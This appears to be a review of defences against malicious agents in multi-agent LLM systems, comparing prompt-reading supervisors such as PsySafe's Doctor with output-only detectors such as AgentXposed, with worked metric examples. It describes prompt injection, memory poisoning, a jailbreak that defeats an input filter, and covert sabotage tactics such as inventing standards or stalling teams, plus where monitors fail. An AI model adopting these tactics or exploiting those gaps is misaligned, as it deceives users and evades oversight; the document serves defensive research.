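# Central supervisors and output-only detectors in multi-agent LLM systems

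## What a detector can see, where it sits and what it may change

A multi-agent LLM system consists of two or more agents, each running on a large language model (LLM), whose outputs affect one another. The agents may exchange messages, write to a shared memory, vote on an answer or hand each other parts of a task. Splitting work among specialised agents can produce better results than one agent working alone, but a single agent working against the others can spoil the group's result.

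Researchers have proposed two broad kinds of defence. A central supervisor is an agent that monitors the others. It has privileged access, typically to the hidden instructions that define their roles, and can often rewrite them. An output-only detector evaluates agents using their messages, actions and any public role descriptions.

### How a multi-agent system runs

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a language model with a role, a memory and a set of tools such as web search. The role comes from the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that users and other agents normally cannot read.

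A user might ask a team of three software-writing agents for a program that adds up a folder of invoices. The planner divides the request into steps and sends them to the coder. The coder writes the program and sends it to the checker, which tries it on a few invoices and either returns it with complaints or passes it to the user. All three agents may run on the same model. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, counts a system as multi-agent if its participants are separately addressable and can affect one another, regardless of how many models they run on.

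For a system that works in rounds, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, write the output of agent *i* in round *t* as

$$R_i^{(t)} = M_i\big(P_i,\ Q,\ \{R_j^{(t-1)}\}\big)$$

Here *M* is the agent's language model, *P* its system prompt and *Q* the user's task. The braces hold the previous round's messages from every agent *j* that may write to agent *i*. For the checker, *P* is the instruction to test code, and the braces contain the coder's program. (Many real systems have no rounds, and each agent acts whenever work arrives in its queue, but the ingredients are much the same.)

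The formula also roughly lists what a detector could inspect. The messages *R* are the easiest to access. The prompt *P* is hidden unless someone grants access to it. As the model *M* processes text, it computes activations, which are long lists of internal numbers that only the model's operator can read.

### How an agent turns malicious

An agent's role can be malicious from the start. *Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that deploys a commercial multi-agent system and assigns one agent a role designed to use up tokens, the units of text that determine the bill. *PsySafe* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds dark personality traits to an agent's system prompt while leaving its ordinary job description in place. Anyone who could read the prompt would have a fair chance of noticing the malice.

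Other attacks occur while the system is running. Wang and colleagues cover prompt injection, false entries in an agent's memory, and the misuse of its tools. In prompt injection, adversarial text gets into an agent's instructions directly or through outside material. If the coder's memory contains a planted note recommending a bad method, its system prompt is still clean, so a supervisor that reads only the prompt will miss the note.

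The agent may also belong to someone else. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) studies groups in which every agent has its own operator, model, memory and configuration. An attacker may control an agent from the moment it joins or take over an honest one during a task. If an outside contractor supplies the coder, the contractor controls everything about it, including its prompt and model.

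Yang and colleagues sort attackers by starting position:

- An external adversary controls content or services outside the system, such as a web page the coder reads.
- A user-level adversary works through the ordinary user interface.
- A member adversary controls one or more of the agents.
- An infrastructure adversary controls shared machinery, such as the coordinator, the message router or the defence itself.

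Most of the detectors compared here look for a member adversary, or for an honest agent that outside content has effectively turned into one. An attacker in the infrastructure position is a particular worry for central supervisors, because such an attacker might control the supervisor itself. Attackers in the same position may still have different capabilities. For example, two attackers who each control one agent may differ in whether they can also alter message routing or shared memory.

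A malicious agent can cause harm through messages that would each look reasonable to a casual reader. In one case that Xie and colleagues constructed, an agent recommends a nonexistent software library as if it were an industry standard. Its teammates adopt the library without checking, and the finished program fails.

### Three questions inside one contrast

Xie and colleagues propose AgentXposed, a detector that builds a personality profile of each agent from its writing and then questions the agents to bring out hidden intentions. They contrast it with PsySafe, in which agents answer a psychological questionnaire and a "Doctor" agent rewrites the system prompt of any agent with a dangerous score. They say the Doctor has "complete access to all prompts and agent internals", while AgentXposed assumes no privileged access and so suits decentralised or black-box settings.

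Zhang and colleagues give the Doctor the questionnaire results and system prompt of the agent that scored badly. The Doctor writes a new prompt, the agent retakes the questionnaire, and the loop repeats until the score is acceptable. The design doesn't use weights or activations, so describing this as access to "internals" overstates it. The access is still considerable, because any agent might score badly and the system must therefore be able to read and replace every agent's prompt.

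AgentXposed needs no privileged access, but Xie and colleagues run it as a single detector over complete dialogue logs and compare all the agents in a team with one another. Under their threat model, the defender cannot see system prompts, yet their design lists each agent's "role prompt" among the inputs to that agent's profile. Elsewhere they mention open-access role information, and the design fits the threat model if "role prompt" means a public role description.

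So "centralised versus decentralised" runs together at least three questions:

- Where does detection happen, at one point or at many?
- What does the detector read: messages, system prompts or activations?
- What may the defence change: nothing, who gets heard, the prompt, or the model's computation?

What a detector can see, where it sits and what it may change can vary independently. *SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) puts a detector inside each protected agent, but each detector has the full transcript of the debate, so its view of the conversation is about as wide as AgentXposed's. Each protected agent keeps a private blacklist of agents it will ignore, so an agent on the checker's blacklist can still talk to the planner.

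G-Safeguard, a graph detector by Wang and colleagues, feeds every agent's messages and the pattern of who can write to whom into one graph neural network, a type of model that learns from items and the links between them. It is as central as the Doctor and has no access to prompts. When the network flags an agent, the system cuts that agent's outgoing links. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents XG-Guard, which cuts the incoming links as well. XG-Guard also scores individual words, on the reasoning that a few malicious words can disappear inside the summary of a long and otherwise innocent message. It learns from normal conversations alone, whereas G-Safeguard needs labelled examples of attacks.

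A detector that reads a model's internal state, rather than only its text, requires control of that model. AcMAS, the system Xu and colleagues built, takes the activations from the last layer of an agent's model as it finishes a response and measures their distance from an average computed over known honest runs. If the distance is too large, AcMAS pushes the activations back towards the average and generates the response again, and the agent stays in the team. This works only with open-weight models, whose parameters an operator can download and run. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) judges messages from other agents using the receiving model's attention patterns, which record how strongly the model weighs each piece of text. The defender therefore needs access to the receiving model but not to the suspect's.

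A trace auditor works after the task is over. In the design by Laws and colleagues, agents sign each delegation and result as the task proceeds, and the auditor later reads the signed record and names the agent responsible for the damage.

*When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) reserves "monitor" for a component that only scores behaviour and "gate" for one that can block it while the system runs. Detection and enforcement can also be split between components. In a travel-planning prototype from *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a sentinel observes a planner, a research agent and a vendor agent and raises alerts, while a coordinator applies the rules and may quarantine the offending agent.

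| Defence | Where detection happens | What it reads | What it may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsySafe's Doctor, by Zhang and colleagues | One point | Questionnaire results and the flagged agent's system prompt | The system prompt, before the agent acts |
| AgentXposed, by Xie and colleagues | One point | The whole conversation, tool use, public role information and answers to its own questions | Talks the agent back to its role, or removes it |
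| SentinelNet, by Feng and Pan | Inside each protected agent | The full debate transcript | Whom that one agent listens to |
| Graph detectors, by Wang and colleagues and Pan and colleagues | One point | All agents' messages and the pattern of links | Links to or from the flagged agent |
| Activation detector (AcMAS), by Xu and colleagues | At each agent's model, against a shared average | Final-layer activations | The activations, and through them the response |
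| Trace auditor, by Laws and colleagues | One point, after the task | The signed record of delegations and results | Nothing in the run |

PsySafe and AgentXposed put the detector in the same place but differ in what it can see and what it may change. If one outperformed the other, we could not tell whether the cause was prompt access, the wider view of the conversation or the choice of response. Yang and colleagues warn more generally that a change of architecture often alters several features at once. They ask researchers to vary one feature at a time where they can and to report the coupled changes where they cannot.

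### Who talks to whom, and who watches

"Centralised" is also ambiguous because it can describe how agents work together or how someone oversees them. A system's topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. Xie and colleagues applied the same detector to three topologies: a centralised one, in which a coordinator divides the task and collects the results; a decentralised one, in which agents discuss and vote as equals; and a layered one, with a hierarchy of roles.

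The planner in the invoice team is a coordinator. It assigns work, but it cannot read the coder's system prompt and nobody has told it to look for sabotage. Adding a supervisor would not change the flow of work. A team of peers with no coordinator could also have one supervisor that reads every prompt.

In practice, the two structures affect each other. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) identifies the coordinator as the natural place to watch for a harmful task that someone has split among several agents, because the coordinator's own record contains every request it has sent. The paper also notes that any such monitor can observe only what the deployer controls, so agents belonging to other parties are black boxes.

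Yang and colleagues treat topology and oversight architecture as separate features of a system. They say oversight may be local, distributed among the agents, or centralised with a view of the whole communication graph or trace (the ordered record of a run's events). A wider view can improve detection and make blame easier to assign, but it may also concentrate sensitive data and control in the overseeing component. They add that claims about a defence can cover only the interactions within its view.

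How much of the system a monitor covers is also separate from how much detail it sees. A local monitor may hold a detailed history of its neighbours, while a global one covers more of the system through coarser logs. In the invoice team, the checker can read every line of the coder's program but may never see what the planner asked for. A supervisor working from a log of summaries could follow the job from request to delivery and still miss a bad line of code.

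This trade-off is a qualitative judgement drawn from many designs, and the survey does not quantify how much a wider view improves detection. Yang and colleagues also found relatively few studies of attacks on shared control machinery, so the argument that concentrating power in a supervisor is dangerous rests for now more on reasoning about what a compromised supervisor could do than on experiments.

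### Counting right and wrong alarms

Suppose a detector examines 100 agents, 20 malicious and 80 honest. It flags 24 agents, 16 malicious and 8 honest.

- **Recall** is the share of malicious agents that the detector flags: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged agents that really are malicious: 16 of 24, or about 67%.
- **False-positive rate** is the share of honest agents that the detector wrongly flags: 8 of 80, or 10%.
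- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80), or about 0.73. It is high only when both are high.

Precision and F1 depend heavily on how common malicious agents are. If the same detector, with the same 80% recall and 10% false-positive rate, examines 1,000 agents of which 20 are malicious, it still catches 16 but also flags 98 honest agents. Precision falls to 14% and F1 to 0.24. Laboratory tests tend to use teams with a large share of malicious agents (Feng and Pan tested groups of eight with three malicious members), so a high F1 from such a test may not hold where nearly every agent is honest.

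The published measurements are also hard to compare because the studies report different metrics. Xie and colleagues report precision, recall and F1 but no false-positive rate. Feng and Pan report overall accuracy, the false-positive rate and the false-negative rate, which is the share of malicious agents missed. Xu and colleagues report precision, recall, F1 and the false-positive rate together, which makes their results the easiest to interpret. When the auditor built by Laws and colleagues looks for attacks that break no protocol rule, its language model assumes that an attack took place and has to name a culprit, so its success rate does not show how often it would accuse an honest agent after a clean run.

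## The case for a supervisor with access to prompts

An agent works under its system prompt in every round. If an attacker has corrupted that prompt, the agent can still write more harmful messages after one is blocked. A supervisor that can read and rewrite the prompt can remove the cause of these messages before the agent sends any.

Output-only detectors can catch a saboteur only from the evidence in its output, and a careful saboteur leaves little. The agent that recommended a nonexistent software library seemed to be giving ordinary advice, but an instruction in its prompt to sabotage the program would have been easy to recognize. Rewriting a malicious prompt also keeps the team intact. If the operator of the invoice team removes a malicious coder, no agent is left to write the program, but a coder with a repaired prompt can go back to work.

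The argument holds only if the corruption is in text that the supervisor can read, the supervisor recognises it, and the new prompt removes the malicious content but keeps the agent's task. The supervisor must also be out of the attacker's reach, and the agents' owners must let it see prompts that they may prefer to keep secret.

Zhang and colleagues presented PsySafe at a computational linguistics conference in August 2024. The models in their experiments are long out of date, but the design implements the argument almost exactly.

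### How the Doctor works

The dark traits in the PsySafe attack include callousness, dishonesty and disloyalty. They can enter through the agent's system prompt, the user's message, or both. In one example, a team asked to improve a social media platform planned features that would encourage harassment.

The Doctor's loop of test, rewrite and retest is modelled on psychotherapy. The test is a 12-item personality questionnaire, and an agent may act only once its total score falls below a threshold. In the rewrite, the Doctor is instructed to turn negative traits into positive ones, add more positive traits, and keep the description of the agent's job, mission and task.

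The questionnaire covers what psychologists call the dark triad: Machiavellianism, psychopathy and narcissism. Four items deal with manipulation, lying, flattery and exploitation. Four more deal with remorse, morality, callousness and cynicism, and the last four with a desire for admiration, attention, status and special favours. An answer of "not me" scores 1, "describes me somewhat" scores 5 and "definitely me" scores 9. An agent that gives *s* answers of "somewhat" and *d* answers of "definitely" therefore gets a total of

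$$T = 12 + 4s + 8d$$

which can run from 12 to 108.

Suppose an attacker has tampered with the coder in the invoice team. The coder answers "definitely me" to the items on manipulation, lying, exploitation, lack of remorse and indifference to morality. It answers "somewhat" to those on flattery, callousness and cynicism, and "not me" to the four on admiration and status. These answers score 9, 5 and 1 points respectively, so its total is 5 × 9 + 3 × 5 + 4 × 1 = 64.

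Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at 20, so the coder's prompt goes to the Doctor. If the coder then answers "somewhat" about wanting status and admits to nothing else, its new total is 16 and it can start work. A second "somewhat" would bring the total to 20 and send the prompt back to the Doctor. Under the formula, an agent passes only if it gives at most one answer of "somewhat" and none of "definitely".

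### Defences that leave the prompt alone

PsySafe also includes a Police agent, which joins the conversation with instructions to check the other agents' responses for safety and correct them. It works from what the agents write and can criticise a dangerous response and urge them to reconsider, but it cannot change their prompts. In their code repository, Zhang and colleagues call the Doctor an "offline" defence and the Police an "online" one.

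The remaining defences in the test were input filters, which screen the user's message before any agent receives it. One used GPT-4 as the judge, and the other used Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe text.

### The 2024 test

Zhang and colleagues compared the defences on AutoGen, a framework for conversations among agents, running GPT-3.5 Turbo. The undefended figures match those for their combined attack, which came through both the system prompts and the user's message. They used 60 safe tasks and 65 dangerous ones. The safe tasks are ordinary requests, such as building an application that displays air-quality data, so any danger comes from the agents. The dangerous tasks are harmful in themselves, such as asking how to steal someone's identity.

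GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged whether each agent's behaviour was dangerous. From these judgements the researchers calculated two rates. The joint danger rate (JDR) for round *r* is the share of tasks in which every agent behaves dangerously in that round. The process danger rate (PDR) is the share in which at least one agent does:

$$\text{JDR}(r) = \frac{\text{tasks in which all agents are dangerous in round } r}{\text{all tasks}}$$

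$$\text{PDR} = \frac{\text{tasks in which at least one agent is dangerous}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

If the planner and the coder cooperate on something harmful while the checker refuses, the task counts towards the process rate but not the joint rate. (The paper's appendix defines both rates for a single round, while the results give one process rate per experiment.)

| Defence | Safe tasks: JDR, round 3 | Safe tasks: PDR | Dangerous tasks: JDR, round 3 | Dangerous tasks: PDR |
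|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 100% | 21.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-4 input filter | 38.3% | 83.3% | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4 input filter, attacker adds a jailbreak | 40.0% | 100% | 26.2% | 89.2% |
| Llama Guard input filter | 45.0% | 98.3% | 13.8% | 49.2% |
| Police | 15.0% | 100% | 4.6% | 98.4% |
| Doctor | 0.0% | 21.6% | 1.5% | 26.2% |

On safe tasks, the Doctor did far better than everything else. At least one agent still behaved dangerously in 13 of the 60 tasks, but the whole team never did so in the third round. With only 60 tasks, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

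On the dangerous tasks, however, the GPT-4 filter did better than the Doctor, because it recognised 95% of the harmful requests and blocked them at the outset. When the attacker added a short instruction to treat the content as safe, the filter caught only 6.2%. It was also of little use on safe tasks, where the request itself was innocent and the filter flagged 16.7% of the messages.

In a separate, larger comparison, AutoGen teams under no attack had a process danger rate of 2.0% on safe tasks and 31.2% on dangerous ones. Against this rough baseline, the Doctor's 26.2% on dangerous tasks is about what an ordinary GPT-3.5 team would produce, but its 21.6% on safe tasks is still well above normal. The two comparisons used different numbers of tasks, so small differences between their results mean little.

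Using GPT-3.5 Turbo as a judge probably did not distort the undefended figures much. A human evaluator reviewed the attacked conversations and found a third-round joint rate of 48.3% on safe tasks, compared with the model's 45.0%, and the same process rate as the model.

### How much of the gap comes from access

The Doctor differs from the Police in seeing prompts, acting earlier and having more power. The test changed all three together, so it can't isolate the value of seeing prompts.

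Timing alone explains much of the gap in the process danger rate. The Police agent reacts to dangerous output, when the task already counts as dangerous, so even a perfect one would have scored close to 100%. Its effect is visible in the joint rate. On safe tasks, that rate fell over three rounds from 41.6% to 23.6% to 15.0% with a Police agent, compared with 50.0% to 46.6% to 45.0% for the undefended team. On dangerous tasks, both teams started at 38.4%, and by the third round the rate was 4.6% with a Police agent and 21.5% without one. This is a respectable result for a defence that can only argue with agents whose malicious prompts are still in place.

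The difference in power also matters. An output-only defence that checked each message before delivery and could block it might have closed much of the gap, but PsySafe did not include one.

The Doctor's writing may also have contributed more than its reading. Zhang and colleagues ran the attack through the user's message alone, with clean system prompts and no defence. Every safe task still produced at least one dangerous response, and the third-round joint rate was 15.0%. If the Doctor had only deleted the dark traits from the prompts, the hostile user message would have remained and the results should have been similar. With the Doctor, however, only 21.6% of safe tasks produced at least one dangerous response, and the joint rate was 0%. The most likely explanation is that the positive traits the Doctor writes into a prompt also help the agent resist a hostile user.

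An operator who wrote the prompts could get that benefit without a supervisor's diagnosis, by restoring each prompt from a saved copy and appending a description of good character to all of them. This narrows the case for the Doctor, whose ability to read and judge prompts is most valuable where the operator can see the prompts but has no trusted originals, for instance because customers or outside developers write the roles.

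A test of access alone would keep the timing and the power to rewrite fixed. For example, one Doctor could see the agent's prompt while another wrote an addition to it from the questionnaire answers alone. Because this test covers only access to prompts and answers, it would not show whether activations help detection.

### A threshold that honest agents fail

Unattacked agents averaged about 30 on the questionnaire, and those in AutoGen scored 33 on safe tasks and 31 on dangerous ones. A score in this range is equivalent to four or five answers of "describes me somewhat". The average unattacked agent would therefore fail a threshold of 20. With that threshold, the questionnaire would have a very high false-positive rate as a detector, and the Doctor would treat nearly the whole team.

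Treated agents did not reach the threshold either. They averaged 44.2 on safe tasks and 41.2 on dangerous ones, down from about 85 and 83 but still far above the level at which the loop is supposed to release an agent. The appendix includes the Doctor's instructions but no maximum number of rewrites and no rule for an agent that keeps failing. The researchers may have stopped the loop after a fixed number of attempts, or they may have measured the reported scores later, after the agents had read the hostile user message. In either case, the low danger rates come from agents that averaged above 40, and readers cannot tell from the paper how many rewrites those agents took.

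Zhang and colleagues also do not report whether the treated agents built what the user wanted. They give danger rates and questionnaire scores for each defence, but a team that refused every request would have a danger rate of zero.

The questionnaire has a more basic weakness. The researchers concede that agents with safe scores sometimes acted dangerously. Across four agent frameworks, the correlation between an agent's score and whether its behaviour was dangerous was 0.41, so scores account for about 17% of the variation in behaviour. Scores are related to behaviour, but they are a weak basis for deciding which agents may act.

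Some individual results show that the score can mislead. In AutoGen, an attack through the user's message raised the process danger rate on dangerous tasks from 31.2% to 76.9%, while the average score rose only from 31.1 to 32.1. No threshold could have separated those attacked agents from ordinary ones. By contrast, GPT-4 Turbo agents under the combined attack averaged over 99 on the questionnaire, yet their third-round joint danger rate was 0% on both kinds of task, even with no defence. At least one agent still misbehaved in 83.3% of the safe tasks. The Doctor's most striking result could not have appeared on that model, which was already available in 2024.

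A malicious role may not involve a dark personality. The agent whose hidden job is to run up the bill by using as many tokens as possible could truthfully answer "not me" to every item. Even if it were sent to the Doctor, the Doctor would be under instructions to preserve its job, mission and task, so reading the prompt helps only if the supervisor is looking for the right thing in it.

### Supervisors that kept the questionnaire or the repair

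*MedSentry* (Chen, Zhen and colleagues, 2025), the closest successor to PsySafe, keeps the personality test but drops the rewriting. The study put one agent with a dark personality into teams of five medical agents running on GPT-4o. An Enforcement Agent screens the team with a ten-item scale and monitors any agent that scores above 60 more closely. It isolates a flagged agent only if the agent's messages then contain concrete signs of danger, such as fabricated data or coercive language, so an honest agent with a high score can stay on the team.

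An evaluator model graded the teams' answers out of 90 against the American Medical Association's principles of ethics. In teams with a leader, the attack lowered the average from about 76 to 72.2, and the defence raised it to 74.8. In layered teams, the attack lowered the average from about 78 to 75.0, and the defence raised it to 76.1, recovering roughly a third of the loss. Chen and colleagues accurately describe the recovery as near-baseline, but the attack had lowered scores by only a few points. The results are for the whole procedure, so they do not show how much the personality scale contributed beyond the check on behaviour.

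Other designs also repair an agent from the inside, but without changing its system prompt. The supervisor in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (2025) reviews an agent's work while the task is running. It sees the team's overall task, the agent's own sub-task, a trace of its recent steps and a summary of its latest reasoning. It can approve the step, correct or condense the information the agent has just received, or give the agent guidance for its next step. The design is meant to save tokens and fix honest mistakes, so it provides no evidence about malicious agents. It does show that a privileged supervisor can have uses besides security, which may make one easier to justify.

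Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PropGuard*, apply a similar kind of access to attacks. Their system records the state of every agent in every round: its response, the messages it received, its memory and the results from its tools. The defence then works in stages:

- A small, cheap model reads only the responses and assigns each state a risk score.
- An inspector agent starts from the riskiest states and follows the links between agents and rounds, using the full record, to find where the bad influence came from and where it went.
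- A language model examines the suspicious region and decides which states are harmful and whether the source was a message, a tool result, a memory entry or the agent itself.
- The system repairs the source, for instance by cleaning the memory entry, and reruns the later steps that depended on it.

PropGuard could therefore remove the planted note from the coder's memory, which the Doctor would miss, and have the coder write the program again.

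Yan and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer than PsySafe to measuring the value of access. They removed the full record, leaving only the responses, and kept the other components. The table gives the share of agents the attack compromised in teams with randomly generated links.

| Attack | No defence | Responses only | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 45.3% | 33.7% | 18.3% |
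| Tool attack | 48.3% | 23.0% | 7.3% |
| Memory attack | 45.7% | 25.7% | 7.7% |

With access to responses alone, the system achieved about 40% to 60% of the full system's improvement, so the additional access made a large difference. Part of that difference came from repair, because a system cannot clean a memory entry it cannot see, and the experiment does not separate the effect of finding problems from the effect of fixing them. The additional material consisted of received messages, memories and tool results, so the experiment supports giving a supervisor deep access to agents in general but does not show how much access to the system prompt adds.

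The same experiments support repairing harmful states over removing them. When the researchers removed the states instead of repairing them, the share of tasks defended successfully fell from 83.3% to 76.7% for prompt injection, from 96.7% to 86.7% for tool attacks and from 93.3% to 85.0% for memory attacks. Removal stops the bad influence but also discards information that other agents needed.

*INFA-Guard* (2026) goes further and replaces a suspected attacker's model, role, memory and plug-ins with those of the agent least likely to be an attacker. It does not replace agents that the attacker has only influenced, but uses a language model to clean their replies. This preserves the links between agents, which suits a debate among similar agents. However, it could leave a team of specialists without a role it needs. For example, if the coder is the suspected attacker and the planner is the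 agent least likely to be one, the team ends up with two planners and no coder.

### Supervisors that check agents against a stated role

The newest designs mostly leave the prompt alone and check whether an agent's behaviour fits its role. In *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), the system's owner writes an Agent Charter for each agent that states its purpose, the kinds of message it may receive and send, and the capabilities it may use. A central control plane records which agents may talk to each other and what should happen after a violation. The system can allow an event, send the agent feedback so that it can correct itself, ask the user to confirm, or block the event. The feedback option is the closest to the Doctor's treatment, but it leaves the agent's standing instructions unchanged.

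With a charter, the checker knows what the agent is supposed to do, which is part of the reason a supervisor would otherwise read the prompt. The charter also provides a definite standard for behaviour, whereas the Doctor had only a general idea of good character. In one test, an agent expanded a request for a quiz for one student into access to all students' records. The agent's local checks allowed this, but the check against the charter blocked it.

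MAS-Guard still uses privileged access when it is available. Kachuee and colleagues distinguish instrumentable agents, whose software lets the guard inspect and stop tool calls as they happen, from opaque agents, for which the guard can see only incoming and outgoing messages. The guard does not need access to the weights or hidden reasoning of either kind. With agents running on GPT-5.6-Terra, the full system reduced the average attack success rate over six benchmarks from 27.1% to 4.8%. Its performance on harmless tasks stayed within the range the researchers had set in advance, which is the kind of evidence PsySafe lacked.

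When they switched off the checks inside the agents and kept only the system-level ones, average attack success rose to 22.0%. Nearly all of the increase came from two benchmarks that test single agents. On three of the multi-agent benchmarks the inside access made almost no difference:

- ACIArena, which tests whether malicious instructions spread between agents: 11.1% without the inside checks and 11.0% with them.
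- AgentLeak, which tests leaks of private information: 5.0% in both cases.
- TAMAS, which includes impersonation and collusion: 2.5% in both cases.

On the fourth, attacks hardly ever succeeded against this model even with no defence. For attacks that pass between agents, a guard that had a good description of each role and could see the messages did as well as a guard inside every agent, which counts against the strong form of the case for access. Opaque agents remain a risk because the guard cannot detect or undo harm that such an agent does internally without showing it in a message.

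The approach depends on good charters. Kachuee and colleagues assume that the owner is trustworthy and that the software connecting the agents is sound, and they warn that a loose charter can let harm through while a strict one can block legitimate work. For the experiments, an AI coding agent wrote the charters after reading each benchmark's documentation and sample cases separate from the test. An owner whose system faces undocumented attacks may not write charters that work as well.

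Judging actions one at a time also has limits. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences in the same test environment, including a monitor that evaluates each action in isolation and a guardian agent that also remembers what happened earlier. On a coding task with several issues to fix, these defences lowered a single compromised agent's attack success by 60 percentage points, but they gave no measurable protection against agents that colluded. None of the defences in the study worked against every type of attack. The attacks followed fixed templates, so an attacker who adapted to the guardian might succeed more often than these figures suggest.

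## The case for judging agents only by their outputs

Most people who use a multi-agent system cannot install a supervisor in it. A company that rents such a system usually gets a chat window and perhaps a log of what the agents wrote to each other, while the vendor keeps the system prompts private. Xie and colleagues designed AgentXposed for these customers.

An agent can harm a task only through what it writes or does. A detector that watches messages and actions therefore has some chance of catching a bad agent, whether the malicious instructions came from its prompt, a planted memory or a poisoned web page. The detector also doesn't depend on the vendor's honesty. If the vendor added an agent role to run up the bill, a supervisor under the vendor's control would be no protection.

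Judging agents only by their outputs works only if the harm shows in time and looks different from an honest mistake. Yang and colleagues point out that a defence meant to prevent harm must act before the effect becomes irreversible. Waiting for more evidence can allow more harm. When Xie and colleagues put an agent that distorted the user's question into a team of coding agents, accuracy fell further as they lengthened the discussion from one round to four.

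### Four covert behaviours

Xie and colleagues wrote four malicious roles that keep up an appearance of cooperation:

- Suboptimal fixation: the agent keeps arguing for a defensible but inferior answer.
- Reframing misalignment: the agent gradually steers the team from the user's question to a related one.
- Fake injection: the agent presents invented facts or standards as common knowledge.
- Execution delay: the agent swamps the team with needless detail and calls for further checks, usually without making the answer wrong.

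An honest agent might do any of these by accident, so a single bad message is weak evidence against it. AgentXposed instead looks for a change in how an agent behaves over the conversation.

### How AgentXposed works

The detector uses HEXACO, a model of human personality with six dimensions: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. Xie and colleagues chose it because psychologists have linked low honesty-humility to deceptive and exploitative behaviour.

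A language model acting as judge reads an agent's role description and early messages and gives it a baseline score out of 10 on each dimension. As the conversation continues, the judge updates the scores. For agent *i*, dimension *k* and turn *t*, the deviation from the baseline is

$$\Delta_{i,t}^{(k)} = \left|s_{i,t}^{(k)} - s_{i,0}^{(k)}\right|$$

and the detector averages it over the six dimensions:

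$$\Delta_{i,t} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\Delta_{i,t}^{(k)}$$

If the average exceeds 1, the detector starts asking questions. Suppose the judge scores the coder in the invoice team as follows:

| | Honesty-humility | Emotionality | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Four messages later | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
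| Deviation | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The deviations add up to 7, so the average is 7/6, or about 1.17, and the coder faces questioning.

The formula ignores the direction of a change, so a coder that became more honest would look as suspicious as one that became less honest. It also gives honesty-humility no more weight than extraversion. If the coder's honesty score fell from 8 to 2 and nothing else changed, the average change would be exactly 1 and the detector would do nothing.

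The questions follow the Reid technique, a method that American police use to get confessions from suspects. The judge writes them for each agent, using the conversation so far and the agent's latest answer. It is told to challenge inconsistencies, present evidence of possible deception and play down the seriousness of deceiving so that the agent will admit to it. The judge updates the six scores after each answer, and the size of the deviation decides whether the agent counts as malicious. Xie and colleagues give the threshold for starting the questions but no separate one for this final verdict.

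AgentXposed therefore needs each agent's individual messages and a way to question that agent. A typical customer has neither, because the product shows only the finished answer.

### What it caught

All the agents in the experiments ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the judge was GPT-4o, both 2024 models. Each attacked team had one malicious agent in a random position, and the teams worked in a centralised, decentralised or layered structure. Xie and colleagues measured the damage on six sets of tasks, with 100 questions from each set for each structure. They tested detection only on conversation logs from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so the results don't show how early the detector would have caught a malicious agent in a live task.

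The results for decentralised teams on MMLU were:

| Covert behaviour | Accuracy lost | Extra tokens used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal fixation | 12 points | 18% | 82% | 74% | 77.6 |
| Fake injection | 9 points | 7% | 78% | 68% | 72.5 |
| Reframing misalignment | 6 points | 12% | 78% | 66% | 71.6 |
| Execution delay | 2 points | 68% | 76% | 56% | 64.8 |

The published percentages are consistent with a test of 80 malicious agents for each combination of behaviour and structure. If so, the detector caught 45 of the 80 delaying agents in decentralised teams and wrongly flagged 14 honest agents. Across all twelve combinations, it would have flagged between 12 and 16 honest agents, while the number of malicious agents it caught would have ranged more widely, from 45 to 62. The paper doesn't report how many honest agents the detector examined, so these counts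 can't be converted into a false-positive rate.

Overt malice was much easier to catch. Xie and colleagues adapted the dark-trait attack that Zhang and colleagues created for PsySafe, and tested another in which an agent confidently stated false facts. In centralised teams, F1 was above 89 for both attacks, with recall as high as 95%.

This test used PsySafe's attack, but the paper includes no run of PsySafe's Doctor. The only other detectors in its results are versions of AgentXposed that replace HEXACO with the Myers-Briggs types (MBTI) or the Big Five, two other personality models. The published figures can't be compared either, because Zhang and colleagues measured how often teams behaved dangerously, while Xie and colleagues measured how many malicious agents their method identified, so these two papers don't show which approach is better at finding covert agents.

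The HEXACO judge had the highest F1 in all twelve combinations, but the comparison was not quite fair. Its instructions were to look for overcomplication, irrelevant factors and attempts to push the team towards suboptimal solutions, which come close to describing the attacks. The Big Five judge got more general advice, for example that low agreeableness may indicate manipulation. HEXACO's lead over the Big Five may owe as much to these hints as to the personality model. The study did not test a judge with the same hints and no personality scores, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

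### How the team's structure changes the result

Detection worked best in layered teams, where F1 ranged from 80.5 for fixation to 70.3 for delay, compared with 77.9 to 66.7 in centralised teams. Xie and colleagues suggest that clearly separated roles make unusual behaviour easier to spot. This is plausible, but the differences are small. For delay, about six more agents out of 80 were caught in layered teams than in decentralised ones, which could easily be chance.

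Team structure made a larger difference to the damage, at least on open-ended tasks. On HumanEval, which asks for short programs, fake injection cut the accuracy of decentralised teams from 84% to 55%, while centralised teams fell only from 72% to 61%. On a biography-writing task, decentralised teams fell from 70% to 45% and centralised ones from 63% to 52%. In a centralised team, bad advice has to get past the coordinator before it reaches the final answer, whereas peers in a decentralised team can pass it around freely.

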